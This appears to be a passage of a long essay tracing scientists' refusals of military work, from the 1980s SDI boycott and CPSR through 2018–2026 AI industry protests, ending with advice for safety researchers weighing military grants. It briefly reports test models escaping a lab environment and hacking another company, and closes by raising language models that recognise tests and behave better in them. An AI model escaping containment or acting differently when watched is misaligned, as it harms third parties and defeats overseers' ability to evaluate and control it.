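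The boycott was not well known even among peace activists. Gronlund spoke to almost 300 of them at a conference in Austin, Texas, and found that fewer than half had heard of it. She thought public opinion had not yet played a big role, unlike in the campaign to freeze nuclear weapons. Weissman spoke at Eureka College, where Reagan had studied, and in a poll taken afterward two-thirds of the senior class opposed Star Wars. No poll was taken before the talk, so it is impossible to know how many he had persuaded.

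Wright met a man in Philadelphia who said that hearing about scientists who refused SDI funding "really convinced me". The boycott was supposed to persuade people like him, who could not check a calculation about lasers but could see that people with something to lose did not believe in the project. Wright did not know how many others felt the same.

Kogut thought the campaign had been more successful with journalists, and cited Time and Newsweek, which had begun to report that Star Wars weapons could also be used to attack. He was frustrated that he could not reach "the average fellow", who tended to believe Reagan. The administration's successes got the front page, he said, and when scientists debunked them "we'll get page 270." The organisers also briefed members of Congress regularly and got the pledge into the Congressional Record. They seem to have reached politicians and editors much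 more easily than voters.

### What changed in the profession

The boycott's clearest effects were on campuses. Wright said that people in the computer room at Cornell talked about Star Wars for weeks and that the pledge made them think about politics as well as technology. But at MIT, Melcher observed that engineers avoided talking about SDI as if it disgusted them, although they normally discussed their ideas in classrooms, hallways and car parks, as they had with alternative energy ten years earlier. Both men had campaigned for the pledge. The silence at MIT could also mean that colleagues with SDI grants did not want an argument, which is close to what Ruina had feared.

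Signers met some retaliation. In 1985 Colonel Paul Theuer, who directed an Army construction laboratory at the University of Illinois, ordered his staff to stop working with scientists who had publicly opposed SDI. He withdrew the order after heavy criticism. In the spring of 1986 Hicks repeated his view that critics should not expect Pentagon money, telling an interviewer that scientists were free to keep their mouths shut and "I'm also free not to give the money." The department replied that he had been speaking hypothetically, though his immediate superior agreed with him. Gary Marchant, who collected these cases for Science for the People, pointed out that officials tended to back down when threats became public, so the threats that succeeded were probably ones that stayed private.

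Scientists in other fields soon copied the pledge. In the autumn of 1987 the Committee for Responsible Genetics and another group began circulating one against work on biological and chemical weapons, and a few hundred biologists and chemists signed it within months. Leonard Minsky, one of the organisers, said that "we were inspired by the success of the Star Wars boycott." Signers promised "not to engage knowingly in research and teaching" that would further the development of such weapons. Unlike the SDI pledge, which ruled out one sponsor's money for any work, this one ruled out a kind of work regardless of who paid for it, so a biologist could sign and still take an Army grant for harmless research.

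Others wanted to extend the boycott beyond SDI. Chris Moore, a Cornell student, argued that if taking SDI money endorsed SDI, taking any Pentagon money must endorse the defence budget, and suggested a pledge to refuse all Pentagon money. Students at MIT asked for a guarantee that nobody would lose funding for refusing military work. At Tufts, where the president had rejected a ban, the faculty voted to have the university's monthly journal list research proposals that involved SDI money. The list had appeared only once when Nadis reported on it.

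Andy Ruina, a Cornell professor of mechanics (not Jack Ruina, who opposed the boycott), thought the boycott's main value was to advertise that scientists could be conscientious objectors. He was uneasy about the argument that Star Wars would not work. It was fine to call the program stupid for that reason, he said, but "lots of weapons will work", which was all the more reason not to work on them. CPSR's founders had the same worry in 1982.

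The boycott did not make physics less dependent on the military. Physics Today reported in June 1986 that SDIO and the rest of the Pentagon were paying for a growing proportion of physics research even as more physicists signed petitions. The young organisers showed that thousands of scientists would object to one programme, but many of those scientists continued to do research for the Pentagon under other budget lines.

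### CPSR after SDI

CPSR kept growing after the pledge stopped gaining signers. It peaked in 1988–89 at 21 chapters and 3,100 dues-paying members, according to Finn and DuPont. By then its members were also working on privacy, workplace computing and how to involve workers in designing the systems they used. In 1988 they criticised an FBI plan to expand its national crime database to track people who had not been charged with any crime, and the FBI dropped the tracking feature. CPSR's president, Eric Roberts, later said that its report had been publicly credited with the decision. The plan was small and specific and had few powerful defenders, so a technical report had a much better chance of stopping it than of stopping SDI.

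The end of the Cold War took away CPSR's original purpose. At its conference in the autumn of 1989, Terry Winograd, then president, asked members to consider what new threats and opportunities computers brought. Several founders were becoming less active, and the foundations that had supported CPSR in its early years had stopped giving. Roberts called the situation that year "the most serious fiscal crisis we have had since our founding". Gary Chapman left, and for some time the organisation could not afford another executive director. Membership fell to 2,100 by 1991 and 1,800 by 1995.

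In 1990 the new Electronic Frontier Foundation gave CPSR $275,000, the largest donation CPSR ever received. The software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, the programmer John Gilmore and the Grateful Dead lyricist John Perry Barlow had started the foundation to defend civil liberties online. They reserved the money for that subject, which had interested few CPSR members before. The donation probably saved CPSR from collapse. The next issue of its newsletter carried the foundation's own documents and Barlow's writing about hackers, and hardly mentioned weapons.

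CPSR's founders were unhappy about this. They had built CPSR on the idea that members should speak in public about what they knew professionally. Winograd wrote in 1991 that lawyers were producing most of the civil-liberties work and that the arguments were legal and social, subjects he had no particular knowledge of as a computer scientist. Ornstein agreed, and Winograd suggested splitting CPSR in two. Jeff Johnson, a board member, wanted to revive the work on unreliable computers in critical systems, particularly military ones, because he did not think the thaw had made it irrelevant.

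CPSR's civil-liberties work was more successful. Marc Rotenberg ran a Washington office that lobbied officials directly, which CPSR had avoided in its early years. In 1994 CPSR helped launch the Electronic Privacy Information Center under his leadership. The foundation's money had run out by about then. The center outlived CPSR, which kept losing members until it dissolved in 2013.

The Public Sphere Project published the announcement, which blamed a general decline of membership organisations. It called CPSR's original concern with artificial intelligence in battle management "probably still pertinent" and said that cheap drones certainly raised the same questions. CPSR gave its last Norbert Wiener Award to Chapman, who had died in 2010.

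## Refusals of military work by AI researchers and technology staff, 2018–2026

In the spring of 2018, five years after CPSR dissolved, AI researchers and technology workers again organised against weapons work. Academics threatened to boycott a South Korean university over a defence laboratory, and thousands of Google employees asked their company to leave a Pentagon project. Both groups got most of what they wanted within a few months. In 2026 a similar protest at Google failed, and the Pentagon blacklisted the AI company Anthropic, which had insisted on limits on military use.

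### The boycott of KAIST

KAIST, South Korea's leading research university, opened a centre for AI and national defence on 20 February 2018 with Hanwha Systems, an arms company. Korean news reports summarised by Fortune (2018) described plans for software for missiles, unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters by the end of the year. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales in Australia, sought assurances from KAIST. Discover's *Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project* reports that he proposed a boycott after two weeks without an answer.

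Fifty-seven researchers from 30 countries signed the *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018). They promised not to visit KAIST, host its visitors or contribute to any research project involving it until the university's president assured them that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of neural networks; Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had campaigned for years against autonomous weapons; and Lucy Suchman, who had directed CPSR's Palo Alto chapter in the 1980s.

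The organisers planned to publish the boycott letter on 4 April. When a reporter contacted KAIST, the university vehemently denied any intention of working on autonomous weapons, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university 'killer robots' boycott called off*. After KAIST's president gave this assurance, the signers ended the boycott.

It is hard to say whether the signers changed KAIST's plans. Discover's headline credits them with ending a "killer robot" project, but KAIST maintained that it had never meant to build such weapons, and the newspapers may have exaggerated. The signers did not ask KAIST to close the centre or stop working with Hanwha, so the president could satisfy them without changing any plan he had acknowledged.

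The signers of the KAIST boycott had more leverage than their number suggests. KAIST had 60 AI professors of its own, and the South Korean military could have hired other engineers, but a university that wants an international reputation can't easily replace the goodwill of the best-known people in a field. The signers also set a condition that KAIST could meet in a day, whereas SDIO could have satisfied the signers of the SDI pledge only by abandoning its programme.

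### Project Maven

In March 2018 the news site Gizmodo revealed that Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. Employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the contract and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". More than 3,100 people had signed the letter by early April, including dozens of senior engineers, according to eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project* (2018). The total soon passed 4,000, and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018) reproduces part of the letter.

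Most of these people wanted their employer to refuse on everyone's behalf and were not refusing anything themselves, which is closer to the ban on SDI research that the Tufts faculty voted for than to the campus pledge. *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (May and Gray, 2018) repeats Gizmodo's report that about a dozen went further and resigned. Outside the company, more than a thousand researchers signed a letter supporting the staff, according to the Software Ethics Casebook.

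The employees had considered that other companies might replace Google. In a passage quoted by Common Dreams (2018), they wrote that the involvement of Microsoft and Amazon "doesn't make this any less risky for Google", because of its history, its motto "Don't Be Evil" and its direct reach into billions of lives. They also warned that the contract would damage Google's ability to compete for talent. Both arguments concerned what Google would lose, so they applied even if the Pentagon hired another company.

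Google decided not to renew the contract. In June it published a set of AI principles that ruled out building AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It later dropped a bid for a $10 billion contract because of these principles. Casilli (2018), an early signer of the academics' letter, pointed out in *An open letter to tell Google to commit* that Google still intended to work with the military in other ways.

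The Pentagon carried on with Maven. By 2026 the project was using an AI model made by Anthropic, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70*. In March 2026 the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had walked away from Maven in 2018 after the protest.

### How Google's promise lapsed

In a separate personal pledge in 2018, several senior people at Google publicly promised not to build, sell or use lethal autonomous weapons, or to help others do so. They included Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, his co-founder Shane Legg, and the Google engineer Jeff Dean. DeepMind also signed as an organisation. Like the biologists who copied the SDI pledge in 1987, they refused a kind of work regardless of who paid for it.

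In May 2024 about 200 Google DeepMind employees, roughly 5 per cent of the laboratory, signed a letter urging the company to drop its military contracts, according to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*. Google also dismissed employees that year for protesting against Project Nimbus, its cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government.

In February 2025 Google removed the promises about weapons and surveillance from its principles, less than seven years after the Maven protesters won them. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement and gave "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" as a reason. By December the Pentagon was offering Google's Gemini chatbot to all its personnel, and in March 2026 Google supplied them with Gemini agents for unclassified work, according to IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed* (2026).

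Hassabis's argument about competition deserves an answer, since a democracy that refuses to build a weapon may have to face one built by a less scrupulous government. Turner (2026) replied in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that Google could supply AI for the uses it approved of and refuse the others. Anthropic tried to do this in early 2026.

### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic accepted military work under a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and the military used its model, Claude, widely. But the company wanted to keep two limits in the contract, against mass surveillance of Americans and against fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and would not let a private supplier decide how it used a product it had bought. In the last week of February 2026, the Pentagon gave Anthropic until that Friday to accept its terms.

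After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies on 27 February to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries. The designation would have required military contractors to cut their commercial ties with the company, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026).

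The Center for AI Safety reports that Anthropic refused to let its AI be used in autonomous weapons because it thought the AI was not yet reliable enough to avoid harming Americans. This resembles the argument Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) made in the 1980s, but an objection based on reliability no longer applies once the model is reliable enough. Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance was different, because surveillance may be more harmful if it works.

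The Pentagon turned to OpenAI, which announced its own agreement on the day of the deadline and said that it protected the same limits, though some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording. Customers boycotted ChatGPT, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned. In a statement that Landymore reported, she wrote that "AI has an important role in national security" but that surveillance without judicial oversight and "lethal autonomy without human authorization" had deserved more deliberation. She objected mostly to how OpenAI had made the decision.

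Jeff Dean and other researchers at Google and OpenAI supported Anthropic, a rival company, in a legal brief in which they argued that its technical concerns were legitimate. The New York Times reported that the brief made some officials more worried that Google might back out of a military deal again.

Anthropic brought two lawsuits, and the results conflict. In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had punished the company for criticising it, and called the measures "illegal and baseless". She accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she also found that Anthropic had no secret access to models already installed in military systems. In 1985 Donald Hicks told senators that he would rather not fund outspoken critics, and there is little sign that the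 Pentagon acted on this, whereas Lin found that the government did punish a critic in 2026.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in the other case, which concerned a different legal rule. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions but held that this rule did not require a bad motive, writing that the question depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, they thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would alter the model to block work the contract allowed.

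Under this ruling the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, though other federal agencies may still buy it. Anthropic was considering a further appeal, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In March, a month after the ban, the military was still using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

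### Google's classified agreement

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, spent those two months trying to stop Google from accepting the terms that Anthropic had refused. He thought petitions and mass resignations would fail because Google could replace a hundred ordinary engineers. The company depended much more on a few stars, so he thought one of them might succeed if prepared to leave. Turner chose Dean, who had signed the 2018 weapons pledge and was helping to lead Google's work on Gemini.

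Turner collected about 250 signatures from colleagues to show Dean that he had support. He also wrote a 25-page set of contract terms. Under these terms, a review body would advise on military contracts, and AI staff would receive a yearly report listing each time management overruled it. He had lunch with Dean in March and sent the proposal to Hassabis in April. Hassabis passed it to two senior policy staff, who never gave Turner a verdict. Turner does not describe what Dean said at lunch and cannot know what Dean told Pichai in private, so his belief that Dean did not use his leverage is a guess.

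On 27 April more than 560 Google employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified work. About two-fifths of them worked at DeepMind and a similar share in the cloud division, according to News Ghana's *Hundreds of Google Staff Demand CEO Block Pentagon's Classified AI Access*. If DeepMind was still about as large as in 2024, some 6 per cent of its staff had signed. The letter soon had more than 600 signatories, including more than 20 directors and vice-presidents, and about 1,000 within a week or so.

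Their demand was broader than Anthropic's. They mainly wanted to prevent autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but they argued that nobody at Google could check what the military did on networks cut off from the outside. "Otherwise, such uses may occur without our knowledge," they wrote, as quoted in Financial Express' *We call on you, Sundar* (2026). This was a strong argument against relying on contract limits, including those Anthropic had defended. But it meant that Google could satisfy them only by giving up all classified work, even work that few of them would have opposed.

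Google signed the agreement the same day. The contract states that Google's AI "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no veto over lawful government decisions. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, said that Google would have to remove technical safeguards if they prevented the government from doing something lawful. He thought OpenAI's contract gave a firmer guarantee on surveillance, though OpenAI had published less of its text. Anthropic's refusal may therefore have helped OpenAI win slightly better terms from the Pentagon in February, when OpenAI was under public scrutiny, but Google accepted weaker terms two months later.

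Google told its staff that it "proudly" works with the military. On 1 May the government listed the company among eight with agreements for AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

Google could also have pointed to competitors in 2018, so their existence doesn't fully explain why it gave way to its employees then and not in 2026. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026), Laura Nolan, who had resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened employees and that the company had made organising harder by closing internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Refusing had also become riskier for the company. Google lost a contract in 2018, but by April 2026 its executives had watched the government try to cut Anthropic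 off from every military contractor.

### The people who left Google

After the agreement, staff at DeepMind's British offices began a campaign to unionise, as Beatrice Nolan (2026) reported. Others resigned, including a Google director who left in June and thought that management had "lost its moral compass", according to Collins (2026). Turner left the same month and published his account in July. By August Dean had left too. Turner welcomed Dean's departure as honouring the 2018 pledge, but admitted that no public information connected it with the Pentagon. If Dean had threatened to leave before the signing, that would have tested Turner's theory that one irreplaceable person could stop the deal.

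Two more DeepMind researchers resigned in October and explained why to the BBC. One of them, Andreas Kirsch, gave mostly safety reasons. He said that Google's governance and oversight were "not sufficient or meaningful enough" for military and classified settings, and he has argued that current AI models are "not robust enough" for such uses, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. Like Parnas, he was a specialist telling the public that it could not rely on his own field's products, but in the interview he did not give, as Parnas had, a detailed technical argument that others could check.

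Sofia Liguori resigned from Google DeepMind because she objected on moral grounds to helping the American and Israeli militaries. She had spent three years using AI to route electricity more efficiently, which had nothing to do with weapons. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she told colleagues the technology would no longer have "a net positive impact on society". She had joined a demonstration outside the office in February, and in April she used sick leave and holidays to stop working for a time. She came to think that petitions had been too weak. "We should have gone on strike this year," she said in an interview quoted by HR NEWS in *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*.

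The resignations have not changed the agreement. *Google DeepMind Engineers Quit Over Military AI* (Dennis, 2026) reports that on 1 December Google was still among the companies cleared to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Google says it reviews military contracts through a consistent process and protects employees who raise concerns. Cameron Chell, who runs a drone company and sells AI for defence, told Dennis that he admired the Google staff but that they could afford their principles because AI paid them so well. His remark doesn't show that they were wrong, but highly paid people can give up a job more easily, which may make their resignations a little less persuasive to outsiders.

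### Protests about AI safety in general

Some people in the industry have used open letters and resignations to warn about AI itself, regardless of who buys it. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They feared that AI systems might soon do AI research, and that progress would then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to slow such research if necessary. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a laboratory environment and hacked another company.

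The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and of Meta's AI division. They gave up nothing by signing and asked nobody to stop work. So broad a group did not agree on everything. OpenAI's Joshua Achiam signed without knowing what form the tools should take, and Danny Sawyer of Google signed although he thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi admired the letter's drafting because people could sign it without agreeing on how great the danger was or whether to slow down yet.

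OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the statement. Altman said in a podcast that companies might have to "pace the rate of AI development" (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). The companies could easily agree because the signers had addressed the government, and the companies had already complained that competition stopped any of them from slowing down alone.

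Hinton protested in a different way. He resigned from Google in 2023 so that he could warn about the dangers of AI without considering how his words would affect the company. He made no demands of Google, and his departure did not stop its research. In 2025 he criticised Google for reversing its position on military AI, which he might have found awkward as an employee. Several more researchers resigned in 2026 over fears that AI could turn against humanity. Liguori thinks these fears distract people from choices that company leaders are making now.

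### The cases beside the SDI pledge

The table includes the 1985 pledge for comparison. None of the figures for experts comes from a proper survey, and only the organisers of the SDI pledge claimed a majority of any group.

| Case | Target | Demand | Share of the relevant experts | Substitutes available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDI pledge, 1985–87 | SDIO and Congress | Signers refuse SDI money and urge others to do so | 57% of faculty in the top 20 physics departments; few known computer scientists | Thousands of other applicants, industry, national laboratories | Programme continued; effect on its budget unclear |
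| KAIST boycott, 2018 | A university | No autonomous weapons without human control | 57 people, including several leaders of the field | Many for weapons research, few for KAIST's reputation | KAIST gave the assurance |
| Maven protest, 2018 | Google | Leave Maven and renounce warfare technology | Over 4,000 employees, a minority; about 12 resigned | Microsoft, Amazon and others | Google left and adopted limits, which it removed in 2025 |
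| Anthropic's limits, 2026 | The Pentagon | No mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons | One of a few leading AI companies | OpenAI, xAI, Google and others | Pentagon dropped Anthropic; courts divided |
| Google staff letter, 2026 | Google | Refuse all classified work | About 1,000 employees; perhaps 6% of DeepMind at first | Other staff and other companies | Google signed; several people resigned |
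| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | US government | Support tools for slowing AI research | Over 1,100 employees, including chief scientists | None needed, as nobody refused work | OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in principle |
| Hinton's resignation, 2023 | Public opinion | Attention to AI's dangers | One of the field's best-known researchers | Google's other researchers | Hinton could speak freely; Google's work continued |

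The share of experts who took part explains little of the results. The SDI organisers recruited most of the leading physics departments and could not stop the programme, while 57 people got what they wanted from KAIST in weeks. Protesters did better when their target could end the dispute without giving up much and cared about its reputation among people like them. This was true of Google in 2018 and of KAIST. It has never been true of the Pentagon, in 1985 or in 2026, because the Pentagon can usually pay somebody else to do the work.

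### Whether anyone remembered the SDI boycott

The participants do not seem to have cited the SDI boycott as a model. The KAIST signers gave the ban on blinding lasers as their precedent, and the Google staff who organised in 2026 drew inspiration from the Maven protest. Neither the KAIST letter nor *Pacing the Frontier* mentions missile defence.

There are still personal connections to the 1980s. Suchman, who had presented CPSR with the choice between moral and technical objections in 1982, in 2018 signed the KAIST letter, which described autonomous weapons as potential "weapons of terror". Hinton moved from the United States to Canada in the 1980s partly out of "disapproval of military funding of artificial intelligence", a phrase Turner quotes. His refusal was broader than the SDI pledge, whose signers could still take DARPA money for AI.

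## What the 1980s protest offers AI safety researchers

AI safety researchers study how AI systems fail and how to stop them from doing harm, and defence agencies now offer to pay for some of this work. In March 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, published a call for proposals titled *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*. A robust system keeps working when its inputs differ from those it learned from, including inputs that an enemy has designed to fool it. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military researchers eye project to assess vulnerabilities of artificial intelligence*, DARPA wants a group equipped to assess the AI in battlefield systems, and knew of nobody who already did this for systems in the field.

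SDIO made a similar offer in the 1980s, when it sought research to make a missile defence dependable, which critics thought was impossible. SABER pays researchers to find out how a system fails, whereas SDIO mostly paid them to help make one work, and that difference matters to anyone deciding whether to apply.

### Parnas's objections to the money

Colleagues told Parnas that SDI was worth keeping because it paid for good research. He replied that they would be taking money for a promise they did not believe, and that the Pentagon was bad at choosing research.

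The point about honesty applies less to SABER. A researcher who doubts that AI will ever be fit for combat can take SABER's money honestly, because the job is to find weaknesses. She would have Parnas's problem if the grant required a robust model that she did not think she could deliver, or if she expected officials to present her tests as proof that the system was safe.

Parnas's complaint about who chooses the research still applies in places. In 2026 DARPA paid for a small programme called AICRAFT, which planned to lend a team of engineers for two weeks to each of six alignment researchers (people who study how to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend). The contractor, AE Studio, also judges the proposals, and it advertises that government procurement marketplaces have rated its alignment work "Awardable". It does research itself, so it is better qualified than the administrators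 Parnas called technocrats, but it gains if the Pentagon spends more on alignment. This conflict of interest hardly matters when each researcher receives $1,000 for about four hours' work, but in a large programme it would repeat the one Parnas saw in SDIO's panel.

Parnas wanted the government to fund good software research through a broader programme run by scientists and engineers. American AI researchers may struggle to find such funding. *The implicated scientist* (Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, 2026) cites an estimate that the potential value of the Pentagon's AI spending rose from $269 million in 2022 to $4,323 million in 2023, when it made up 95 per cent of all federal funding for AI. Potential value is what contracts could eventually pay, and presumably covers purchases as well as research, so the military's share of research grants is probably much lower.

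Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, AI researchers in Montreal, want their colleagues to refuse military money where they can and to seek funding from civilian agencies and foundations. They argue that even basic research brings universities and the military closer together and makes the relationship seem normal. Their evidence comes largely from *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024), which Suchman, formerly of CPSR, wrote with David Gray Widder and Sireesh Gururaja. The three read Pentagon calls for proposals from 2007 to 2023 and found that some calls for basic research favoured applicants who would build long-term relationships with the department or train students for defence jobs.

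Ionson paid for campus research from the Pentagon's budget for advanced development and promised to treat it as openly as basic research. AICRAFT's organisers say that theirs is basic research. Both cases suggest that an applicant can learn more from the selection criteria and the contract than from the budget category.

Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia accept that some people, such as junior researchers and foreign students, cannot afford to refuse military funding. They suggest that those who take the money look for ways to "sabotage" military agendas through collective action. They may mean only protest, but if they mean secret sabotage, it is terrible advice for a safety researcher. If she weakened a system that officials had paid her to make more reliable, the fault could kill soldiers or civilians, and nobody would have reason to trust her colleagues' warnings afterwards.

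### The case for accepting

The military already uses AI and will keep using it whether or not safety researchers help. The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources on one screen and helps officers choose targets. It grew out of the project that Google left in 2018. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran. Scientists who refused SDI money could hope to stop a system that nobody had built, but a researcher who refuses to test Maven leaves it in use, possibly with faults that she would have found.

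Accepting military work can also give a researcher knowledge that outsiders lack. SDI's own scientists gave the Senate some of its best evidence against an early missile defence. A researcher who has tested a military system can tell Congress what happened, and officials will find her harder to dismiss than someone who has only read about it. The people who run the system may also take her advice, although managers at Google ignored Turner's detailed contract proposals.

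Some results of military-funded research would help civilians. Methods that stop an enemy from disguising a missile launcher with a misleading pattern might also stop a vandal from using a sticker to confuse a self-driving car. Parnas thought the wider usefulness of SDIO's research was a reason to fund it elsewhere, but a researcher with no other funder may reasonably settle for a military grant.

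The main weakness in this case is that a more reliable weapon may be used more often. CSIS calls the first day's total in Iran a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Suppose, for illustration, that commanders without such a system strike 100 targets a day and choose one in 100 wrongly, which makes one mistake a day. If better testing halves the error rate and the system lets them strike 1,000 targets, they make five mistakes, so more people may die by mistake even though the researcher improved the software. But if commanders would have expanded the bombing anyway, her work cut the mistakes from ten to five. Which comparison is right depends on whether commanders were waiting for evidence of reliability before they relied on the system, and the Pentagon's quick adoption of Maven suggests that they mostly weren't.

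### What to find out about a grant

An applicant can settle much of this by asking about the particular grant.

| Question | Answer that favours accepting | Answer that favours refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Can she publish a finding that the system fails? | Yes, after a fixed delay for repairs | Only if the agency approves |
| What will she test? | The system in use, or a close copy | A stand-in that leaves out the hard parts |
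| Who will receive her results? | Someone with power to restrict the system | Only the office that promotes it |
| How will officials use her participation? | They agree not to cite it as support | They count participants when asking for money |
| Can her group manage without a renewal? | Yes | No, because salaries depend on it |

The right to publish unfavorable results is the most important term in a researcher's contract, because without it she cannot warn anybody and her silence may look like approval. She should accept some delay, since an enemy could use the details of a weakness in a fielded weapon. A sensible contract would let the agency fix the weakness first and let her publish the failure rates after, say, six months. She needs this in writing, because Ionson's promise of unclassified work on campuses did not extend to applications.

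Whether accepting funding amounts to endorsement depends on how the funder uses recipients' names. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, posted on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, openly describes this university programme as a crucial step towards getting alignment research into "government and military applications". According to GovSignals, its sponsors include DARPA, the Air Force and an intelligence research agency, but also the National Science Foundation. Universities receive 12-month awards and demonstrate their results to a governing council. A professor who joins is openly helping the military to use AI, but she isn't vouching for any one weapon, whereas the campus pledge against SDI rested largely on the fear that applicants for its funding were doing that.

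A researcher with no moral objection to a weapon should take a grant to test a system already in use by attacking it, if she can examine the real system and publish what she finds. She should refuse to help promise reliability that she does not expect to achieve. If she would object to the weapon even if it worked, as Sofia Liguori did at Google DeepMind, good contract terms give her no reason to change her mind.

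### Parnas's six features and the Maven Smart System

Parnas listed six features of SDI's battle-management software that would prevent anyone from trusting it. Maven is a useful comparison because it is an AI system that helps direct weapons in a war, and much about it is public.

SDI's programmers would have had to write software for targets they had never seen. Maven's developers know far more, because American satellites and drones have photographed radars, launchers and vehicles for years. But an enemy can still hide or disguise them, and DARPA's *SABER* page says that much of the work on robustness has dealt with natural changes in data, such as a new environment. The world also changes without enemy action. On 28 February 2026 an American cruise missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. *AI Plays Major Role in the War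 on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that American intelligence maps still showed the building as part of a military base. Smith had described the same sort of mistake in 1985, with the radar at Thule as the example.

SDI's programmers also could not know which of their own computers and sensors would survive the first minutes of an attack. This problem applies only partly to Maven. China or Russia could jam its links or attack its satellites, but officers who lose some of its data can wait, use older methods or leave a target alone. None of these would have been possible for SDI with missiles already on their way. Maven's most serious loss of a component so far came when President Trump gave federal agencies six months to stop using Anthropic's model Claude, which Maven relied on for its language functions. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said he couldn't simply switch on other models,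 because connecting one to classified networks takes a lot of work.

Parnas also said that nobody could test the SDI software realistically before it was needed. Maven is very different in this respect. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it in a series of exercises in 2023 and 2024, and CSIS estimates that it now has about 80,000 users. In the exercises, about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting team from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. That result measures speed and staffing, but it doesn't show whether the targets were correct. Use in war is only a partial test of that too, because a damage report can make a strike look successful when the bomb destroyed the building it was aimed at, even if that building was a school.

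A nuclear war would have left no time to correct software errors, but American forces bombed Iran for weeks. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Programmers could fix faults during the campaign, and commanders could stop relying on a function that failed. So Parnas's fourth feature does not apply to the system as a whole, though it does apply to each strike, since nobody can correct a mistake after the missile lands.

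The fifth feature of SDI that Parnas listed was its strict deadlines. A defender has only a few minutes to stop a ballistic missile, but most buildings will be in the same place tomorrow. Commanders hurry to hit the enemy faster than it can recover, but they can choose to go more slowly. If an officer spent 20 minutes checking each of 1,000 targets, the work would take 333 hours, or about 42 people working one eight-hour shift each. That takes a lot of labor, but it is possible, which it would not have been for SDI. AI that defends a ship against a swarm of drones would be much closer to the case Parnas had in mind.

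Parnas's last feature, a huge program with many changing parts, describes Maven best. In 2024 the version used by American forces in the Middle East drew on 179 data sources, and that number has since grown. Connecting every source to one platform takes 179 links instead of the 15,931 needed to connect every pair, but a fault in the platform can then affect every user. Palantir says it can run the system with different language models. This protects the Pentagon against losing a supplier but weakens the evidence from past use, because a new model may make different mistakes and engineers must start counting its successes again. Unlike SDI, Maven grew gradually from a tool for sorting drone video, so its developers had years of experience with similar systems, which Parnas said SDI's designers lacked.

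SDI's two most damaging problems, the lack of a realistic test and the lack of time for repairs, mostly do not apply to Maven. Parnas's essay gives no reason to think that Maven cannot become reliable, but it does give reason to worry about an AI system built for a war that nobody has fought, such as one that would coordinate weapons in the first hours of a war with China.

### When the model can recognise a test

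The language models inside such systems raise a problem that Parnas did not foresee. He worried that a test would differ from the battle without the testers noticing, but a language model may detect the difference and behave better in the test.

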